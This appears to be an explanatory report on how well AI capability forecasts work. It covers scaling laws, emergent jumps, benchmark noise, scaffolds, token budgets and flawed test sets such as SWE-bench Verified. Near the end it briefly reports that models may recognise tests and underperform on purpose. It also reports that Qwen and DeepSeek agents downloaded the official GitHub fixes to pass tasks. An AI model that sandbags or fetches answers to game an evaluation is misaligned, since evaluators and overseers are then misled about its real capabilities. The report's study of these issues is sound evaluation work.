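If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 raises exact-match success from 11% to 60%. The larger improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three percentage points, which a small test may miss. At 0.50, the true success rate is 0.1%, and a model with that rate scores zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

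A score of this kind can still follow a simple law. Taking logarithms turns the formula into −log(accuracy) ≈ *L* × (−log *p*), where −log *p* is the loss per token. If that loss falls as a power of compute, then −log(accuracy) does too. OpenAI and Krajewski et al. used this power law to predict accuracy directly.

Errors in real answers aren't independent, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly. They also tested the models on more problems, which showed that even the smallest model scored above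 chance.

The same team found that more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules. A better test used LaMDA, a series of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer. The team also produced jumps on purpose, using small networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks' average error fell smoothly with size, but jumps appeared when the team counted only the images with an error below some cutoff.

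Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even while the scores stayed near chance. But they considered the scoring rule at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. They added that nobody can tell from a smooth loss at what scale the score will start to rise. This second objection matters more for forecasting, because a smooth measure helps people predict a test score only if they can convert one into the other.

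### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo don't claim that every jump is an artifact, and later work found some that remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation from the phonetic alphabet as examples. It also criticizes the statistic that the BIG-Bench analysis used to flag possible jumps, which divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighboring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, far below the threshold of 100, although the last model scores 70 percentage points higher than the one before it.

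Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on some benchmarks began to improve only at a particular pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU; C-Eval, a Chinese exam; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The team also measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice, and the threshold remained with both.

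The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-choice question by giving every option 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong guesses without learning any answers. A steady trend in a smooth metric may therefore have nothing to do with the ability in question.

A threshold in loss would help forecasters because loss is the quantity they predict best, but they can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

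Zhao, Qin and colleagues suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that some jumps depend on luck in training. They trained hundreds of copies of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result switched from failure to success at one size. A researcher who trains a single model per size, as most do, could therefore see either a jump or a smooth trend. The two groups remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. Below a certain size, no copy succeeded.

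In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a small Qwen2.5 model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored the 25% expected from guessing or higher. A model three times as large learned the format every time. So part of a jump on MMLU may come from a model learning to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They think MMLU's questions are harder.

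Zhao and colleagues experimented on networks far smaller than any commercial model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also used such small networks, and reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces. If luck matters as much in large models as in these small ones, forecasters with a perfect benchmark and a perfect scaling law could still predict only the probability that the next model will have an ability.

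### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how the relationship between compute and performance weakens on the way to a multiple-choice score. An evaluator usually computes the score in four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
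2. Convert it back into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Mark the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The study applied these steps to five model families on 12 benchmarks. For every question, it calculated how closely the result of each step tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Step 2 doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlation stayed the same. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75, and step 4 reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

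Most of the error arises in step 3, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The right answer has half of the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong ones 5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen to 40%, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

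In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together, perhaps because larger models are better at distinguishing plausible answers from implausible ones. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve this, because a shift in probability from one wrong answer to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out.

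The Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. This qualifies the 2023 advice to use smooth metrics. A smooth metric can still be hard to predict if it depends on probabilities that don't follow a known trend.

These correlations are for single questions, and they don't measure how many points a forecast will miss by. A mark of 0 or 1 on one question will never track compute closely, but the average of thousands of marks can, as Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts showed. Better theory might also help. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a scaling law to each wrong answer on every question, though they don't know whether such laws would extrapolate.

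### How the number of attempts changes the forecast

When a model has to write out a solution, evaluators often let it try several times and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how the number of attempts, *k*, affects predictions. They used Pythia, a series of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They fitted

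$$-\log Q_k = E_k + \frac{A_k}{C^{\alpha_k}}$$

where *Q<sub>k</sub>* is the success rate with *k* attempts and *C* is training compute. *E<sub>k</sub>* sets a ceiling on the success rate that no amount of compute can raise.

On GSM8K with one attempt, *E* was about 2, which puts the ceiling on the success rate at *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%. With 100 attempts or more, *E* was close to zero and the ceiling disappeared. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with the largest number tested, so success also improved faster with compute. The models were the same in each case, but someone who extended the one-attempt curve would conclude that bigger models of this kind could never solve more than about 14% of the problems. That ceiling probably comes from fitting a curve to weak models that rarely succeed on the first try.

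But more attempts didn't make the forecasts more accurate. The team hid the result of the most expensive model and predicted it from cheaper ones. With one attempt or 100, the prediction was reliable only if the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of the most expensive model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about 1/30 of it.

They also tried predicting success from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The constants in this formula barely changed even when they fitted it only to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its predictions were only about as accurate as those based on compute, and to use it, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

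### Noise and prediction error

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much the quality of a benchmark affects predictions across 30 benchmarks. They define the signal of a benchmark as the gap between the best and worst models of similar compute, relative to their average score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

Noise is how much one model's score varies near the end of its training. It is measured as the standard deviation of the scores of the last several checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training, divided by their mean. Consecutive checkpoints are almost the same model, so most of the difference between their scores is noise. To check this measure, the team trained 20 extra models, 10 with different random seeds and 10 with the training data in different orders. Scores on benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also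 varied more between these models.

Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for a large model. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as models with one billion parameters did. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well. A benchmark with little noise is still unhelpful if all the models get nearly the same score.

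Heineman and colleagues used the two-stage method of Bhagia and colleagues to predict the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Benchmarks on which the large model's scores were noisier tended to have larger prediction errors. The correlation was 0.65, so noise is associated with about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks (R² = 0.43).

Noise does not necessarily cause 43% of the error. The team divides both the noise and the error by the model's score, so a low score tends to inflate both. On Minerva MATH 500, for example, the forecast missed by 17 points, which was 306% of the true score of about 6%. The noise is also often much too small to explain the miss directly. On ARC Challenge, the large model's score varied by about 1.4% late in training, but the forecast was off by 13%. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, the score varied by about 1.9%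 and the forecast was off by 69%.

### What better measurement gained

Averaging checkpoints is the cleanest test of whether noise causes forecast error, because it reduces the noise in the small models' scores without changing what is being forecast. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each small model, the error fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error in forecasting the average score over all 30 fell from 1.03 points to 0.86. They also tried replacing the usual score with the loss on the right answer, measured in bits per byte of text.

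| Benchmark | Error in predicting the usual score | The same, after averaging checkpoints | Error in predicting the loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| MMLU | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 11.6% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 13.0% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 20.6% | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 3.2% | 3.2% | 32.4% |
| DROP | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.8% |

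Averaging checkpoints halved the error on GSM8K, which suggests that noise caused much of the error there. It made no difference on ARC Challenge or DROP, where the forecasts probably failed because the fitted curves had the wrong shape or the small models gave too little information about the large one. Averaging can't remove the noise that comes from a run's random seed, though, because all the checkpoints in the run share that seed.

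Switching to the loss had a much larger effect. In the team's main comparison of the two kinds of score, it lowered prediction error on 73% of benchmarks, and on 90% it made small models a better guide to which dataset to use. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, because small models almost never solve these problems but do give the solutions a measurable probability. Prediction error rose on SQuAD and a set of *Jeopardy!* questions, where the loss was already low and an error of a given size was therefore a larger percentage of it.

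This improvement isn't directly comparable with the one from averaging, because the forecast now has a different target. Someone who predicts the loss on MBPP to within 0.5% still doesn't know how many programs the model will get right. That number has to be estimated in the second stage of the forecast, which adds its own errors.

Heineman and colleagues also tried dropping the subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. With only the best 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, small models' scores identified the better dataset 2.6% more often than with the full test. On AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, keeping six subjects improved this by 5%. Noise in the large model's score also fell. Some of the low-ratio subjects may have bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would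 be there by chance, so this is only weak evidence of a link.

Adding questions improved most benchmarks up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. AutoBencher had the noisiest scores of the six benchmarks compared, despite having more than 30,000 questions. Just 300 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler version of ARC Challenge, gave a steadier score. Extra questions reduce the noise that comes from which questions happen to be on the test, but not the variation in a model's ability between checkpoints.

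### Small models and large models need different tests

The 13-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. The largest training runs now use more than 10<sup>26</sup>, over 250 times as many. A benchmark's usefulness can change a lot over such a range. Heineman and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, but only 2.0 at 32 billion. On Minerva MATH 500, the ratio rose from 0.9 to 4.3.

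The way the questions are asked matters too. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six Norwegian two-billion-parameter models that differ only in their training text, using two reasonable scoring setups. One had the models rate the full text of each answer and counted how often the right answer came first. The other listed the answers with letters and recorded the probability of the right letter. The setups also combined scores across tasks differently. The better model changed between setups in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and the training text that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other.

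In a wider comparison that included models with seven billion parameters or more, Qian and colleagues found that small models gave clearer results when they were scored on the probability they assigned to the full text of the right answer. Lettered choices and plain accuracy became more competitive as the models grew. A forecaster who uses the best test for small models will therefore often have to predict a large model's score on a different test.

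Developers already work this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later series of open models, describes using substitute metrics for models of up to one billion parameters, adding examples to noisy tests, and removing the noisiest tests. To forecast ordinary accuracy from substitute scores, a developer needs some models that score above chance on the ordinary test, as Meta had with Llama 2.

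## How much does a score depend on how the model is run?

Most of the experiments so far tested models on short questions, without tools. A model that works as an agent, acting in a loop until it finishes a task, leaves its evaluator many more choices, and each of them can change the score. The evaluator chooses:

- the prompt, which describes the task and the form of the answer
- the tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser
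- the scaffold, including how much of its earlier work the model still sees
- the token budget
- the number of attempts, and how to combine them into one score
- the feedback the model gets on an answer before it tries again
- whether to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples

Some score differences come from software that evaluators often overlook. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that companies hosting open models sometimes returned errors or cut answers short, and did so more often with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with an established model. These failures can lower the newest model's score, so a forecast based on that score would start too low. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, between two interfaces to the same model. Prompts mattered less. When Epoch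 AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on 198 science questions, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

### Gains from techniques added after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, pointed out that forecasters had paid little attention to improvements made after a model's initial training. They reviewed techniques of five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

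$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

*C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute needed to train a model that scores equally well without the technique. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several tests of facts and math, it beat the largest GPT-3 model, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

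Most of the techniques raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raised them more than a 20-fold increase would. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those increases equal one year and nearly two years of growth. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

Adding these gains together in a forecast would be a mistake, because each applies only to the tasks that the technique helps with. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the training compute on instruction following, but didn't help with many other language tasks. Some techniques also need much more compute to run. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions was worth more than 26 times the training compute on a math benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Davidson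 and colleagues took all their data from other papers and didn't have high confidence in any single estimate.

Developers now build several of these techniques into their models. Asking a model to think step by step raised scores on many benchmarks more than a ninefold increase in compute would have, but reasoning models now do this without being asked. Evaluators still largely choose the scaffold and the token budget.

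### Scaffolds

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about 33% and 62.2%, came from very different scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed it one attempt. When the conversation grew too long, their scaffold deleted the oldest messages. The strongest public scaffolds were often designed with knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

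Evaluators have reported smaller but still considerable gaps for later models. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when it moved from a public scaffold, or "harness", to one built by its developer, xAI. But different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, and most such comparisons use only one run of each model with each scaffold, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

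In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds: the commercial product Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran the same combinations of model and scaffold to check how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold flipped the result of 13% of tasks in the median case, and rerunning the same scaffold also flipped 13%. They ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks and could rule out a difference of more than five points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

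There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other scaffolds, apparently because some responses hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Faults like these can affect a score much more than the design of a working scaffold does.

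A blog post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR's time horizons miss much of the recent progress because METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares both products with METR's own setups. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The blog post could still be right about everyday use, since people usually check on these products as they work, while the models in METR's tests work alone.

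These results suggest that the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a poor guide to how much scaffolds matter for today's models on similar tasks. Part of the reason is that SWE-bench Verified is nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds on a set of 391 tasks, which left little room for improvement.

The gaps can still be large on other kinds of work. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on tau-bench ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold. But that comparison used only 15 tasks, and scores could differ by 13 points between runs with the same scaffold.

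### Token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), written mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied the compute budget and kept the scaffold fixed as a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

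Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

Each model did five runs of each task under each of two conditions. In the first, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the second, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended after a correct answer. A run in either condition counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a run received the score of its best answer, and the feedback in the second condition was the number of points.

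McFadyen and colleagues then used the logs to calculate how much each model had achieved at every smaller budget. This table compares average results at the full budget with those at the largest budget published evaluations typically allow, across the six models and both conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, in tokens | Full budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
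| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to large programs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

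The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their typical budgets were already large. Published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro start at about 473,000 tokens, and the table uses the top of the range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program.

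Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. On some benchmarks they also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. To cover more models, McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI data on ten models and 71 hacking puzzles. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94 on the puzzles, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. Newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks.

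The gain on FrontierMath is very uncertain. With 12 tasks, each counts for 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the gain, so the average is a poor predictor of any one model's gain.

The study may also have missed some gains. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and few ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed models to try new approaches might have made better use of the token budget.

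Forecasters often can't correct for differences in budget because they don't know what the budgets were. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including company announcements and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Gaps that grow or shrink between generations

An elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a test and what it can do when run well. A forecast's slope is still right if this gap is constant, but not if the gap changes from one generation of models to the next.

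In an invented example, a company releases a new model every six months, each with twice the true time horizon of the last. Test A always shows half the true horizon. Test B has a fixed token budget that is ample for the first model, but the share of the true horizon it shows falls by a fifth with each new model, from 100% to 80%, 64% and 51%.

| Month | True horizon | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
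| 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 6 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 18 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8.2 hours |

Both tests measure the newest model's horizon at about eight hours. The company will actually reach a horizon of 128 hours 18 months later. A forecaster who extends the trend from test A predicts that this will take 24 months, six months too long. One who extends the trend from test B predicts 35 months, because the horizon on that test seems to double only every 8.9 months.

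More generally, suppose the true horizon doubles every *T* months and the ratio between the true and the measured horizon doubles every *G* months. The measured doubling time *T*<sub>m</sub> is then given by

$$\frac{1}{T_m} = \frac{1}{T} - \frac{1}{G}$$

In the example, *G* is 18.6 months. If the gap is constant, *G* is infinite and the measured doubling time is correct. If the gap shrinks, *G* is negative and progress looks faster than it is.

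AISI found that a larger token budget helps newer models more on its hacking puzzles. It measures performance by the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. For the best current models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI.

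A fixed token budget tends to lower newer models' scores more, because the tasks at the edge of their ability are longer and more of them exceed the budget. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task grew as a power of the time the task takes a skilled person, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 in its own tasks and in METR's. A task twice as long therefore takes 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

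AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the maximum below $60, so budgets of this size are fairly realistic. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and models from November 2025 or later kept improving at budgets where older ones had mostly leveled off.

The preliminary time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed when METR gave the model 32 million tokens in Claude Code instead of 8 million. This result covers only one model, but it suggests that the error in METR's software trend isn't as large as the error on hacking tasks.

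The gap between scaffolds can also shrink from one model to the next. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified for two successive Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9% and 70.4%. The apparent progress between models was therefore about three times as large in the simple scaffold (12.1 points) as in the elaborate one (4.0 points).

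Hu and colleagues found the same narrowing when they tested Qwen models on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where a model has to write a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. On the full benchmark, it raised the scores of the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models by 8.8 and 7.3 points. A forecaster who relies on a simple scaffold may therefore overestimate the pace of progress in fixing bugs and underestimate it in writing whole programs. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models specifically on bug-fixing tasks, which would make the scaffold matter less on those tasks.

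A model may also score too low because it recognizes a test and behaves differently, or because it underperforms on purpose. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites research showing that models can underperform strategically, and recommends that developers present measured capabilities as lower bounds. But models don't always seem to recognize tests. In METR's trials with Codex, GPT-5 ended many fully automated runs by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. If newer models recognize tests more often and hold back, the gap between measured and actual capability will also grow with each generation, and a larger token budget won't close it.

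### Scores that are too high

Some ways of running a model credit it with more than a user would get. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 10%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. An evaluator who counts the best of ten attempts would report 65%, but a user who can't tell which answer is right would do no better than 10%.

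McFadyen and colleagues' main results have some of this problem, because they counted a correct answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then abandoned them. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

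Feedback on whether an answer is correct can also inflate a score. A programmer with a set of tests can realistically provide that feedback, but someone with an open scientific question has no answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have solved by trying every option.

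Counting the best of several runs can also affect the slope of a trend. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten runs and counted a question as correct if any run succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones. A trend in best-of-ten scores would therefore show slower progress than a trend in single-run scores.

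Choosing the best model after seeing the results adds another error. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks to estimate how accurate the answers would be if someone always chose the best model for each question. Picking the model with the highest average over its ten runs inflated the estimated accuracy by up to 8.7%, because some of those models were just lucky.

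After correcting for it, Fowler and colleagues found that choosing the best model for each question would cut errors by 54% compared with the best single model at the same cost. Also choosing the best answer from several runs would cut them by 82%. The first figure assumes that someone knows in advance which model is best at each question, and the second assumes a judge that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. Both figures are better read as upper limits than as gains a user could get today.

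Tools can raise a score by giving a model access to the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, Qwen and DeepSeek models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked web access.

Inflated scores seem to be less common on tests that are simple to run. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs, and most matched closely. But a test like GPQA has no scaffold to tune and no tools to misuse, so this is weak evidence about the scores developers publish for agents.

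## Do benchmarks measure the ability that is being forecast?

An evaluator can run a model well and still get a misleading score if the benchmark has faults. Different faults have different effects on a trend line:

- Wrong or ambiguous questions make full marks impossible. Scores level off below 100%, so progress seems to stop too early.
- Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data. It raises scores without raising ability, as does any trick for passing the scoring rule without doing the task. The trend becomes too steep if newer models benefit more.
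- Saturation hides further progress.
- A gap between the test and real work can make a forecast useless even if the predicted score turns out to be exactly right.

### How a hidden ceiling bends a forecast

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so no model can score above 90%. Suppose also that on the other questions, the odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong answer) quadruple every six months. The score then follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 90%, and four models released six months apart score 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the bad questions fits a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% to these scores. The fitted curve is within three points of every score, but it soon predicts scores above 90%.

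| Months after the fourth model | Fitted curve | Actual score | Right answers on valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 97.0% |
| 12 | 98% | 89% | 99.2% |
| 18 | 99% | 90% | 99.8% |

The forecaster expects the score to pass 90% within four months, but it never does. People who watch the later scores may make the opposite mistake and conclude that progress has stalled, because the gain per half-year drops from 20 points to 7 and then 2. But the error rate on the valid questions is still falling fast, from 11% to 3% to 0.8%.

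Progress looks slower than it is even before the scores flatten. From the third model to the fourth, the apparent odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.7, while the true odds rise by a factor of 4. A forecaster who knew the ceiling could correct these distortions by dividing every score by 0.9.

### The ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

Real ceilings are hard to estimate. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem report and the old code, and its solution has to pass tests the model can't see. Some of the tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

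The tests in the original SWE-bench (2023) rejected many correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were still invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Including likely invalid tasks among those that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. The highest score a system could achieve by solving every valid task would therefore be between 90% and 95%.

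OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit that found more errors. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). If all 82 are impossible to solve, the highest possible score on the benchmark is about 84%. The most common fault was a test that requires a detail missing from the task description. For example, one set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

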